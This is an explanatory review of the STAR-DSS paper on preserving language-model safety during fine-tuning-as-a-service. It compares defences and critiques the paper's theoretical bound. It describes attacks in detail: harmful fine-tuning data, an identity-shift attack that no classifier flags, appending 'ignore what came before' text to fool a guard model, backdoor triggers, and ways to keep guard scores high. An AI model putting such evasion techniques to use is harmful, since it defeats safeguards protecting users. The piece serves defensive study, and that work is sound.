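# STAR-DSS: using a guard model's token scores to keep language models safe during fine-tuning

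## How fine-tuning weakens a model's safety, and the earlier defences

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task. It can also undo the safety training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy called STAR-DSS, which changes the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so that the model learns from the safe parts of a training response and stays near its original behaviour on the unsafe parts. ShengYun Peng, Seongmin Lee and Duen Horng Chau work at Georgia Tech, Pin-Yu Chen at IBM Research and Jianfeng Chi at Meta. They released the paper in May 2025, presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year, and last revised it on 22 December 2025.

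### Fine-tuning as a service

The team had in mind companies that fine-tune models for their customers. *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common arrangement, in which a customer uploads labelled data, the provider trains its own safety-trained model on them, and the customer gets a customised model that runs on the provider's servers. The provider does not repeat the expensive safety training after each upload. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, points out that this assumes the model will still refuse harmful requests after training on the customer's data.

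Fine-tuning often weakens a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) paired ten harmful requests with harmful answers and uploaded them to OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading commercial model. The job cost less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 other harmful requests and used GPT-4 to grade each answer for harm from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, ten examples raised this share from 0.3% to 50%, and fifty raised it to 80%. The ten-example attack on Llama took only five updates of the weights.

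Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. Peng and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data severely damaged the safety of six open models from Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (November 2026), which presents a defence for code generation, treats it as established that even limited harmful fine-tuning can substantially weaken a model's safety.

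Nor does the upload have to be harmful throughout. Huang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into a dataset for classifying the sentiment of sentences. With 5% of the data harmful, the model's harmful score rose by more than 15%, while its accuracy on the sentiment task hardly changed. A provider that checks only whether the customised model does its job would therefore notice nothing. (Harmless data can erode refusals too, though less.)

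STAR-DSS only works if the provider runs the training and chooses the loss. Anyone who downloads openly released weights can fine-tune them with the ordinary loss, and no change to a provider's training code will prevent it. Qi and colleagues considered both this case and the one where users upload data to a provider's fine-tuning service, but STAR-DSS can protect models only in the second. OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to organisations that had never used it on 7 May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new jobs. Other providers still offer fine-tuning. For example, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists models that customers can train on Amazon's cloud.

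### Losses, guard models and test sets

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate every token (a word or piece of a word) in every response. It uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the next training token. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. A safety-trained model gives a very low probability to "Sure, here is" after a request for malware, so a harmful example starts with a high loss and produces a strong correction. This may partly explain why so few examples are enough to weaken its safety.

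Several defences limit how far the model may move from where it started. One measure of that movement is the KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q), which gives the distance of one probability distribution, p, from another, q, in units called nats. Suppose the reference model, which is the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, refuses a request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. If the fine-tuned model does each with probability 0.5, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.51 nats. If the probabilities had stayed the same, it would be zero.

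A guard model is a language model that classifies whether a prompt and response are safe. An early example, *Llama Guard* (2023), is built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes the IBM family that supplied the guard model for the main STAR-DSS experiments. One of its examples pairs a question about putting sand down someone's pants with a numbered list of instructions. The correct output is "Yes", for unsafe, and the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" also yield a confidence score. If the model output "No" instead, that would be a false negative, a harmful example classified as safe. A guard model that classifies 3 out of every 100 harmful examples as safe has a false-negative rate of 3%.

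The experiments on STAR-DSS use a few public datasets. PureBad represents a malicious customer's upload. Following the attack by Qi and colleagues, it contains only harmful requests with harmful answers, 100 in all. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built GSM8K, which stands in for an honest customer's upload, from 8,500 grade-school math problems in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. In one problem, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solver has to find the total.

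Two lists of harmful prompts test a model's safety after fine-tuning. HEx-PHI is the set of 330 requests from Qi and colleagues, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) and contains 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions. Two other tests, MMLU and ARC-Challenge (ARC-C), show whether a defence has damaged the model's general ability. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many academic and professional subjects, and ARC-C is a set of school science questions.

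### The earlier defences

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) changes the safety training, before customers fine-tune the model, and is meant to make the model more resistant to harmful data. Huang, Hu and Liu noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts the model's embeddings, the internal vectors that pass from layer to layer, even for the prompts used in safety training. At each step of safety training, their method computes the disturbance of the embeddings, up to a fixed size, that would most raise the loss on the safety data, and then updates the weights with that disturbance in place. Each step takes two passes through the model instead of one, but the provider does this training only once for all customers and needs no knowledge of their data.

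*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) repairs the model after fine-tuning. LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on representing the change to each weight matrix. Safe LoRA subtracts the weights of the raw base model from those of its safety-trained version, and treats the difference as the direction of safety in each layer. It then projects the customer's weight change onto that direction, and keeps the projected change in layers where it differs too much from the original change. About 11% of the layers needed this in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The repair uses no data and no further training. It assumes that the difference between the two sets of weights represents safety, but that difference also contains everything else that turned a text predictor into a chatbot.

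Safe Instruct adds safe examples to the customer's data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 hostile questions, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate safe replies, mostly refusals, and mixed varying numbers of the pairs into 20,000 ordinary training examples. Adding about 3% safe examples improved safety substantially, but adding too many made the model refuse innocent questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill weeds. Their models had no prior safety training. When Qi and colleagues tried the same method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, mixing 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones reduced the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% rate before fine-tuning.

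LISA also uses safe data but keeps it separate from the customer's data. The provider alternates between training for some steps on safe examples and for some steps on the customer's data. Huang and colleagues found that this worked poorly when the safe phase was short, which they attributed to the weights drifting too far between switches. They therefore added a penalty, (ρ/2)‖w − w′‖², where w is the current weights, w′ is the weights at the last switch, and ρ sets the penalty's strength. A strong penalty limits the drift, but it can also keep the model from learning the customer's legitimate task.

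*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses safe data only to choose among the customer's examples. It gives each example a weight and searches for the weights under which a model trained on the customer's data has the lowest loss on a trusted safe set. To find them, it trains two copies of the model side by side, one on the safe set and the weighted customer data, the other on the weighted customer data alone. If the copy trained with the safe set fits an example worse than the other copy does, the example probably conflicts with safety, and SEAL lowers the example's weight. The provider then fine-tunes the model on the top-ranked share of examples. Because the provider fixes that share in advance, it would still train on harmful examples if the whole upload were harmful.

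Pin-Yu Chen, who co-wrote the STAR-DSS paper, also co-wrote SEAL, Safe LoRA and the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues. Some of the comparisons in the STAR-DSS paper are therefore with Chen's own earlier work.

Guard filtering is the simplest of these defences and the hardest to outperform. It drops every training example that a guard model flags as unsafe and fine-tunes on the rest as usual. OpenAI was already screening uploads in 2023, but the attacks by Qi and colleagues got through. When Qi and colleagues ran three off-the-shelf moderation tools on 100 harmful answers, the tools flagged between 17% and 27% of them. GPT-4, prompted as a judge, flagged all 100, so a better classifier helps a great deal.

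Screening the training text with a classifier does not catch every harmful example. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples in which the assistant takes on the identity of an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and cheerfully carries out harmless instructions. None of the classifiers they tried, including GPT-4, flagged any of the ten. After ten passes over them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful grade of answer to 87.3% of the test requests when addressed by its new name. The text of such examples is harmless, but the attitude they teach makes the model unsafe. Any defence that relies on a classifier to screen the training text has this gap, and STAR-DSS presumably has it too.

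### Static and dynamic safety shaping

Peng and colleagues focus on a different failure of guard filtering, which occurs when a response mixes safe and unsafe text. In an example from their conference slides, a prompt requests a script to exploit vulnerabilities in an FBI database, the response supplies sample Python code, and the guard model flags it. They then append two sentences to the response, one saying that it contains nothing harmful and the other telling the reader to ignore what came before. The guard model now classifies the example as safe, and the customer's model is trained on it, including the code.

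Another of their training examples mixes safe and harmful content more openly. The prompt again asks for a script to attack a database. The response starts with a refusal, switches to "Sure" and gives code for moving money out of a bank, then ends with a second refusal on ethical grounds. Supervised fine-tuning would train the model to imitate the whole sequence, including the switch from refusing to complying. A filter would either keep the example, which changes nothing, or drop it, which removes the refusals along with the code. Giving the whole example a lower weight would weaken what the model learns from both the refusals and the code.

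Peng and colleagues call all such treatment static safety shaping, meaning that the defence keeps, drops or weights each training example as a whole. The term suits guard filtering and SEAL well. They also apply it to Vaccine and Safe LoRA, where it fits less well because neither judges individual examples. Their alternative, dynamic safety shaping (DSS), changes the training signal within a response. Ideally, the model would learn from the refusals in the bank example and nothing from the code between them. How close a method comes to this depends on how it locates the unsafe part. An earlier method, Deep Token, uses only token position and restrains the model most on the first few tokens, whereas STAR-DSS uses a guard model's scores of the response as it unfolds.

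## How STAR-DSS weights the training loss, and what its safety bound proves

STAR-DSS scores the safety of each short stretch of a training response, and the score sets how strongly the model imitates that stretch. Peng and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how harmful the fine-tuned model can be, but the proof would apply equally to a model trained any other way.

### The STAR score

STAR stands for Safety Trajectory Assessment of Response. To compute the score at some point in a response, the provider feeds the guard model the prompt and the response up to that point. The guard model then gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The score uses only the logits of the two tokens that stand for "safe" and "unsafe" (for Granite Guardian, "No" and "Yes"):

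STAR = σ(logit_safe − logit_unsafe), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference between the two logits into a score between 0 and 1. Equal logits give a score of 0.5. If "safe" leads by 2.9, the score is 0.95, and if "unsafe" leads by 2.2, it is 0.10.

Peng and colleagues interpret the score as the chance that the response will remain safe if it continues, and compare it to a value function, which predicts future reward in reinforcement learning. This interpretation is generous, because the formula uses only the guard model's judgment of the text so far. The score therefore cannot fall until something in that text looks harmful.

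The provider computes a score at the end of every M-token chunk and applies it to all the tokens in that chunk. In the main experiments M is 5, so a 200-token response gets 40 scores. The provider computes the scores once, before training, and stores them.

This order of scoring defeats the two reassuring sentences that got harmful code past a guard filter. A filter uses a single verdict on the whole response, including the reassurance. In STAR-DSS, the score of the fifth chunk depends on the first 25 tokens, so nothing the customer appends later can change it. When Peng and colleagues added the two sentences to every response in PureBad, the average score stayed near zero through the harmful text and rose sharply only near the end. The two sentences do get high scores, so training still teaches the model to write them after harmful text, but it teaches the model very little of the harmful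 text itself.

When a response opens reassuringly, the average score starts high and drops as the response turns harmful. On the math solutions in GSM8K, the average stays near 1 throughout.

Peng and colleagues also scored the bank example word by word, with Llama Guard-3-8B as the guard model. The score rose during the opening refusal, dropped sharply at the harmful part and rose again during the closing refusal, even though the harmful part was still in the guard model's input. This is the same weakness that makes a filter vulnerable to the reassuring sentences, but here it helps, because the model being fine-tuned should learn the closing refusal. This approach depends on how well guard models judge unfinished responses.

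### The loss

For a token in a chunk with score s, the loss is

s × CE + (1 − s) × λ × KL

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the training token. KL is the divergence of the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities from the reference model's, given the same prompt and preceding training text. The constant λ controls how strongly the fine-tuned model is pulled towards the reference model, and Peng and colleagues set it to 0.5. The loss for a response is the sum of the losses for its tokens.

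Suppose a response like the bank example has three chunks, with scores of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.80, and that every token has a cross-entropy of 2.0 and a KL divergence of 0.2. SFT would give every token a loss of 2.0. STAR-DSS gives these losses:

| Chunk | STAR score | Imitation part | KL part | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening refusal | 0.95 | 1.900 | 0.005 | 1.905 |
| Harmful code | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.290 |
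| Closing refusal | 0.80 | 1.600 | 0.020 | 1.620 |

The model therefore imitates the refusals at nearly full strength and the code at a tenth of full strength. The loss reduces to the SFT loss when the score is 1, and to the KL term, which pulls the model towards the reference model, when the score is 0.

That pull is zero at the start of training, because the fine-tuned model is still identical to the reference model, and it grows as the model moves away. If the guard model gave every chunk of an upload a score of exactly 0, the model would never move, and the provider would get the same result by discarding the upload. The KL part has an effect once something else has moved the model, such as other examples or harmful chunks that scored a little above zero.

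Even a guard model score slightly above zero can noticeably raise the probability that the model complies with a harmful request. In a simplified example, the reference model refuses a request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, the choice is a single token, and the training response complies. SFT would push the probability of complying towards 1. With λ at 0.5, the STAR-DSS loss is lowest when that probability is 0.12 for a score of 0.01, 0.23 for a score of 0.10, and 0.68 for a score of 0.5. A real model learns from many examples at once, so these numbers only illustrate the balance between the two parts of the loss. The loss limits how far a harmful example can move the model, but the limit loosens as the guard model's score rises.

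### Deep Token's fixed schedule

Deep Token, the earlier method that restrains the model by token position, grew out of the finding that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a harmful answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, after comparing safety-trained models with their base versions token by token. They also gave the harmful requests in HEx-PHI to the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but to only 2.1% when the researchers forced every answer to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

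Harmful fine-tuning also does most of its damage in the first few tokens of a response. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, those tokens had the highest losses, and the model's predictions for them moved furthest from the original model's. After six weight updates, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer) had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%.

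They concluded that protecting the first few tokens might protect the model. In their loss, each token's cross-entropy gradient (the direction and size of the correction it produces) has the weight

w = 2σ(β × Δ)

where Δ is the log-probability of the training token under the original model minus its log-probability under the fine-tuned one. At the start Δ is zero and w is 1, as in SFT. As the model learns to favour the token, Δ becomes negative and the weight shrinks, faster when β is large. Once the model has made a token ten times as likely as before, w is 0.89 for β = 0.1, 0.48 for β = 0.5 and 0.02 for β = 2. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all the others. Peng and colleagues report the first value as 0.2, which would restrain the first token less if they also used it in their own comparison.

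The schedule is the same for every response. It puts almost no restraint on harmful text that follows a harmless opening of more than five tokens, and Peng and colleagues built an attack that exploits this gap. It also applies its full restraint to the first tokens of harmless responses. In tests by Qi and colleagues, this lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on GSM8K from 41.7% with SFT to 37.4%, although Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's accuracy did not fall.

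The KL part of STAR-DSS pushes a harmful token's probability back down. Deep Token can slow the model's movement towards that token almost to a stop, but it can't reverse it, because w is never negative.

Deep Token has the advantage of restraining a response's first tokens whatever the response says. This helps with the "Absolutely Obedient Agent" examples, which contain nothing for a guard model to flag. When Qi and colleagues ran this attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 79.5% of harmful requests after SFT and on 8.1% after training with their loss.

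### Chunk size and cost

Smaller chunks follow the text more closely but need more passes through the guard model. Peng and colleagues timed the scoring on one machine with eight A40 GPUs, using the 2-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian. Scoring 100 PureBad responses took 1.15 minutes at M = 1 and 0.28 minutes at M = 5. Raising M to 15 reduced the time only slightly more, to 0.21 minutes. An 8-billion-parameter guard model took about three times as long at M = 5.

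Scoring GSM8K responses with the smaller guard model at M = 5 took 0.15 minutes per hundred, so all 8,500 problems would take about 13 minutes. The provider can also score one batch while the model trains on the previous one. These times exclude the KL term of the loss, which also requires running the reference model on the training data.

Peng and colleagues tested how chunk size affects safety by fine-tuning on PureBad with the two reassuring sentences appended, this time with λ = 1. The safety score is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a judge model, here GPT-4o, rates safe. On HEx-PHI it fell steadily as chunks grew, from 73.6% at M = 1 to 70.6% at M = 5, 68.5% at M = 10 and 65.2% at M = 15. On AdvBench the scores at the same chunk sizes were 86.9%, 82.9%, 84.2% and 81.5%. HEx-PHI has 330 prompts, so chance alone can move a score near 70% by two or three points, and the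 overall decline is stronger evidence than any single step.

One likely cause of the decline is how the chunk in which the reassurance begins is scored. The guard model scores it at the end, after reading some of the reassurance, and that score also applies to the harmful tokens at the start of the chunk. As a result, up to four harmful tokens can be scored too leniently at M = 5, and up to fourteen at M = 15.

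### The theorem and its proof

Peng and colleagues state their safety guarantee as

Harm(new) ≤ Harm(reference) + √(2ε) + δ

Harm is the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a prompt drawn from some fixed distribution. ε is the KL divergence of the new model from the reference model over whole responses, averaged over prompts. It equals the sum of the token-by-token divergences along responses that the new model writes. The last term, δ, is the guard model's worst-case false-negative rate, which is the highest probability that it scores a harmful chunk at τ or higher. The threshold τ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that appears only in the theorem, since the loss uses the scores directly.

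The proof mainly uses Pinsker's inequality. If one distribution has a KL divergence of D from another, their probabilities for any event differ by at most √(D/2). Peng and colleagues apply this to the event that a response is harmful, then average over prompts to get Harm(new) ≤ Harm(reference) + √(ε/2). For tidiness, they replace √(ε/2) with √(2ε), which is twice as large, to get their Lemma 4: Harm(new) ≤ Harm(reference) + √(2ε).

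Next they divide the new model's harmful responses into those with at least one chunk that scores below τ and those in which every chunk scores τ or more. Lemma 4 bounds the probability of the first kind. For the second kind, they argue that each response contains a harmful chunk and that the guard model misses such a chunk with probability at most δ. Adding the two bounds gives the theorem.

### What is wrong with the bound

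The theorem is true, but it proves much less about STAR-DSS than it appears to. The objections below follow directly from the definitions and the proof, but they are not from Peng and colleagues.

Lemma 4 covers every harmful response, regardless of how its chunks score. It gives the theorem's inequality without δ, so adding δ only loosens the bound. In a remark after the lemma, Peng and colleagues write that they use it only where the guard model scores the text as safe, but in the proof they use it for the responses with a low-scoring chunk.

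The term δ is a worst case over all harmful chunks, so it can't be measured as an error rate on a test set. The guard model in STAR-DSS is deterministic and gives the same chunk the same score every time, so the probability that it misses a particular chunk is either 0 or 1. If the guard model would miss even one harmful chunk, δ is 1, and the theorem guarantees only that the harm rate is at most 100%. A provider cannot substitute the 3% of PureBad examples that a guard model misses, because that figure is an average over one dataset. δ also concerns scores on text that the new model writes, whereas STAR-DSS uses the guard model only on the customer's data, so δ does not measure how the guard model's mistakes during training affect the new model.

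The KL term has a different problem: it can easily be too large. √(2ε) reaches 1 when ε is 0.5 nats for a whole response. Over 200 tokens, that averages 0.0025 nats per token, an eightieth of the 0.2 in the worked example. The tighter √(ε/2) allows four times as much, or 0.01 nats per token. Even with the tighter version, ε must be at most 0.005 nats for the entire response to guarantee that the harm rate rises by no more than five percentage points. Useful fine-tuning will usually move a model much further than that on the customer's own task. Even on harmful prompts, a model that has learned to refuse in different words can have a large ε and be as safe as before.

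Peng and colleagues try to show that training with their loss keeps ε small. They claim in Lemma 2 that ε is at most the expected loss divided by λ × m, where m is the smallest value of 1 − STAR among the chunks. The proof treats two different averages as equal: the divergence along the customer's training responses, which is part of the loss, and the divergence along responses the new model generates, which is ε. A model could match the reference model closely on the training text and still differ from it elsewhere.

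Even without that mistake, the lemma would give no useful limit, because m is close to zero whenever any chunk is clearly safe. If each chunk in the worked example has five tokens, the total loss is about 19.1. Dividing by 0.5 × 0.05 gives a limit of 763 nats, although the divergences in the example add up to 3. Safer text raises the limit further. If the opening refusal had scored 0.999 instead of 0.95, the limit would be around fifty times higher.

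Lemma 4 still shows that a model that stays close to a safe model stays safe. This is a sound reason to include a KL penalty in the loss. But the lemma holds for any two models, however the new one was trained, so it also applies to a model trained with Deep Token. Peng and colleagues nevertheless list their guarantee among the advantages of STAR-DSS over Deep Token, whose hand-set schedule they say offers none.

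## The authors' experiments against other defences

Since the theorem guarantees so little, the case for STAR-DSS depends on experiments. Peng and colleagues found that models trained with STAR-DSS were safer than those trained with any other defence they tried, often by a wide margin. But they were only slightly safer than models trained with guard filtering when the provider could add trusted safe examples to the training data.

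### The set-up

The main comparison used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about one billion parameters. The customer's upload was either PureBad alone or GSM8K math problems with some PureBad examples mixed in. For each upload, the provider had either no trusted safe data or some from Safe Instruct, which makes four scenarios. STAR-DSS and guard filtering both used Granite Guardian-3.1-2B, which misses 3% of PureBad.

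GPT-4o judged the safety of answers to HEx-PHI and AdvBench. Its instructions list kinds of harm but don't include usefulness as a criterion, so a nonsensical reply can count as safe. A model that scores well only because it has stopped making sense should have low accuracy on MMLU and ARC-C.

The authors ran each rival defence with the training settings from its released code. This is common practice, but those settings may not suit such a small model. Safe LoRA and Deep Token, for instance, were developed on models with seven or eight billion parameters. In a severe case, the model scored 0.09% on ARC-C after Vaccine, where guessing would score about 25%. Yet in one of the math scenarios, a model with the same ARC-C score solved 28% of the GSM8K problems, so it had probably stopped giving its multiple-choice answers in the expected format. These runs are weak evidence of how Vaccine would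 perform on a model that suits it.

### Harmful uploads

The table gives safety scores, in percent, after fine-tuning on PureBad. A dash means that the defence needs safe data, or that the paper does not include that run.

| Method | HEx-PHI, no safe data | AdvBench, no safe data | HEx-PHI, with safe data | AdvBench, with safe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.85 | 3.27 | – | – |
| Vaccine | 10.61 | 10.96 | 33.33 | 63.27 |
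| Safe LoRA | 5.45 | 3.88 | 38.48 | 61.35 |
| Deep Token | 35.76 | 51.54 | 83.94 | 98.85 |
| Safe Instruct | – | – | 46.36 | 68.65 |
| SEAL | – | – | 7.88 | 8.27 |
| LISA | – | – | 69.39 | 87.12 |
| Guard filtering | 56.36 | 79.23 | 91.52 | 99.23 |
| STAR-DSS | 72.12 | 89.42 | 93.03 | 99.62 |

The paper's headline claim is that STAR-DSS beats the best earlier defence by 20.41%. This is the average of its relative gains in the two columns without safe data, which are 27.96% on HEx-PHI (from 56.36 to 72.12) and 12.86% on AdvBench (from 79.23 to 89.42). In percentage points, the gains are 15.8 and 10.2.

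This scenario is a poor test of a defence, because the upload contains nothing worth learning. Before any fine-tuning, the model scored 75.45 on HEx-PHI and 90.19 on AdvBench, so a provider that threw the upload away would have done slightly better than one that used STAR-DSS. The results do show that a model trained with the STAR-DSS loss can go through 100 harmful examples ten times with little loss of safety. They also show that a filter can fail by missing only a few examples. With a 3% miss rate, about three of the 100 got through, and the model still lost 19 points on HEx-PHI.

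With safe data, STAR-DSS's lead over filtering fell to 1.5 points on HEx-PHI and 0.4 on AdvBench, which is too little to separate the two methods. Both scored well above the untouched model. Filtering improved on it because the filter removed nearly all of PureBad, leaving mostly examples of good behaviour. SEAL did badly because it kept 80% of the customer's data.

### Math uploads with some harmful data

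The math scenarios are closer to what a provider would face with an honest but careless customer, because the data include a useful task for the model to learn. In the scenario without safe data, Peng and colleagues made 5% of the upload harmful. In the scenario with safe data, they mixed GSM8K, PureBad and safe examples in a ratio of 9:1:1, so a tenth of the customer's own data was harmful.

| Method | HEx-PHI, no safe data | AdvBench, no safe data | GSM8K accuracy, no safe data | HEx-PHI, with safe data | AdvBench, with safe data | GSM8K accuracy, with safe data |
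|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.15 | 4.23 | 32.98 | – | – | – |
| Vaccine | 5.76 | 8.85 | 19.79 | 58.79 | 91.92 | 28.28 |
| Safe LoRA | 3.64 | 6.92 | 33.51 | 76.36 | 97.12 | 34.27 |
| Deep Token | 3.03 | 0.96 | 12.36 | 44.55 | 77.50 | 7.96 |
| Safe Instruct | – | – | – | 73.94 | 89.50 | 34.95 |
| SEAL | – | – | – | 13.03 | 15.77 | 34.19 |
| LISA | – | – | – | 83.94 | 96.54 | 16.68 |
| Guard filtering | 41.82 | 55.19 | 34.65 | 83.33 | 94.23 | 35.56 |
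| STAR-DSS | 85.45 | 95.00 | 36.39 | 86.06 | 97.50 | 35.10 |

The result without safe data is the strongest evidence for STAR-DSS in the paper. STAR-DSS led filtering by 44 points on HEx-PHI and 40 on AdvBench, and the model learned the math at least as well, though its 1.7-point lead on GSM8K could be chance. The comparison shows that STAR-DSS does not reduce math accuracy relative to SFT, but it omits the model's GSM8K accuracy before fine-tuning, so it does not show how much math the model learned.

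Filtering did worse here than on the fully harmful upload, which at first seems odd because the guard model is the same and there are far fewer harmful examples. A likely explanation is that filtering PureBad leaves almost nothing to train on, so the model barely changes, whereas training on the math problems still changes the weights, and nothing in the filtered data preserves the refusals. STAR-DSS keeps the harmful prompts in the training data and trains the model to stay close to its original responses to them, which reinforces the refusals. If this is right, much of the benefit comes from the KL term rather than from finding the unsafe part of each response. A run that filtered the data and applied the KL term to the rejected examples would test this, but the paper does not include one.

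Neither part of the loss explains why STAR-DSS made the model ten points safer on HEx-PHI than it was before fine-tuning. The KL term keeps the model close to its original version, and the other part trains it on math solutions, which do not teach refusal. Perhaps the model became more reluctant to answer in general, or began to answer harmful prompts in a style that GPT-4o rated as safe. Whatever the cause, the ten-point gain is too small to account for STAR-DSS's 40-point lead over filtering.

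With safe data, STAR-DSS's lead shrank again, to 2.7 points on HEx-PHI and 3.3 on AdvBench, and filtering was slightly ahead on GSM8K. The model trained with LISA was nearly as safe but learned much less math, as expected from a method that penalises changes to the weights. SEAL's failure is harder to excuse in this scenario because it discarded a fifth of the customer's data, and only a tenth was harmful. A good ranking would therefore have removed every harmful example.

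Peng and colleagues chose λ, the strength of the pull towards the reference model, using the test scores from the 5% scenario. They tried four values:

| λ | HEx-PHI | AdvBench | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.12 | 94.04 | 35.56 |
| 0.5 | 85.45 | 95.00 | 36.39 |
| 1 | 83.94 | 94.04 | 35.33 |
| 2 | 71.21 | 82.12 | 35.86 |

The authors write that they tuned the method in different attack scenarios from the main experiments, to avoid overfitting. But the row for λ = 0.5 is the same result they report for STAR-DSS in this scenario. They did not tune the rival methods this way. This matters little in practice, because even the worst value of λ beat filtering by 29 points on HEx-PHI and 27 on AdvBench. The drop in safety at λ = 2 is more puzzling. A larger λ should pull the model closer to the untouched one, yet its scores fell below the untouched model's on both benchmarks.

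### Disguised data, backdoors and prefilled answers

In one of two tests that disguised the harmful examples, the authors added a misleading ending to every PureBad response. This raised the share of harmful examples that Granite Guardian-3.1-2B missed from 3% to 34%. With filtering, the model's safety score fell to 3.63 on HEx-PHI and 14.81 on AdvBench. With STAR-DSS, the scores were 70.91 and 84.62. These results support the design of STAR-DSS, which was intended for this case.

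In the other test, each harmful response began with a refusal longer than the five tokens that Deep Token protects most. Models trained with SFT or Deep Token learned to refuse and then comply. Deep Token scored 5.76 on HEx-PHI and 0.96 on AdvBench, no better overall than SFT. STAR-DSS scored 78.18 and 91.92, a little higher than on undisguised PureBad. The added refusal may have helped, since the guard model scores it as safe and the loss teaches the fine-tuned model to imitate it.

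Each disguise exploits a known weakness of one rival defence, and the paper compares STAR-DSS only with that defence and SFT. Neither disguise was designed to defeat STAR-DSS. An attacker who knew about the method would try to keep the score high throughout the response, for example with text that is harmful only when read as a whole or that the guard model's policy does not cover. The experiments do not show how well STAR-DSS would defend against such an attack.

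In the backdoor test, the training data paired harmful prompts with refusals unless the prompt contained a trigger phrase, in which case the answer was harmful. A model trained on such data can look safe until someone uses the phrase. SFT scored 30.91 on HEx-PHI and 38.08 on AdvBench, against 89.70 and 98.85 for STAR-DSS. The trigger is in the prompt and the answers are openly harmful, so an ordinary filter might also have caught most of the triggered examples, but the paper does not report results for filtering on this test.

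The last test is of an attack on the finished model that involves no harmful fine-tuning. Some services let users write the start of the model's answer, so a user can make the answer begin by agreeing to a harmful request. Under this attack, the untouched model answered only 13.27% of AdvBench prompts safely. STAR-DSS raised this to 44.42%, so more than half of the answers were still unsafe. The STAR-DSS model was trained on math, harmful and trusted safe data together, so the safe examples may account for some of the improvement. The authors did not test any other defence against this attack.

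### Other models and datasets

Peng and colleagues repeated the PureBad test on five more models, the largest with eight billion parameters, and found that STAR-DSS recovered most or all of the safety that SFT removed. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT reduced the HEx-PHI score from 61.82 to 3.94, while STAR-DSS raised it to 80.00. They take results like this as support for their theorem, but the theorem only limits how much worse a model can get, so it gives no reason to expect an 18-point improvement from training on harmful answers.

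Llama-2-7B-Chat allows a fairer comparison with Deep Token, because it is one of the two models for which Qi and colleagues chose their settings. On this model, Deep Token scored 86.67 on HEx-PHI and 95.38 on AdvBench, while STAR-DSS scored 96.36 and 99.81, and the untouched model scored 97.27 and 99.81. STAR-DSS led by about 10 and 4 points, compared with 36 and 38 on the smaller Llama. Deep Token's low scores in the main comparison are therefore due in large part to settings that did not work well on other models. One can count this against Deep Token, as Peng and colleagues do, since a provider would have to retune it for each new model.

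In their conference slides, Peng and colleagues say that STAR-DSS beats Deep Token by a large margin in both safety and capability. But the capability scores on the slide, 47.34 and 46.52 on MMLU, are less than one point apart. The GSM8K results support the claim better, although Deep Token's accuracy is suspiciously low. It is 12.4%, compared with 33.0% for SFT, whereas Qi and colleagues found a loss of only about four points on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

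Results on two other harmful datasets were similar to those on PureBad. After training on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled for harm, the small Llama scored 5.76 on HEx-PHI with SFT and 75.45 with STAR-DSS. After training on multi-turn conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, it scored 21.82 with SFT and 75.15 with STAR-DSS. Neither experiment included guard filtering.

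### How much the guard model matters

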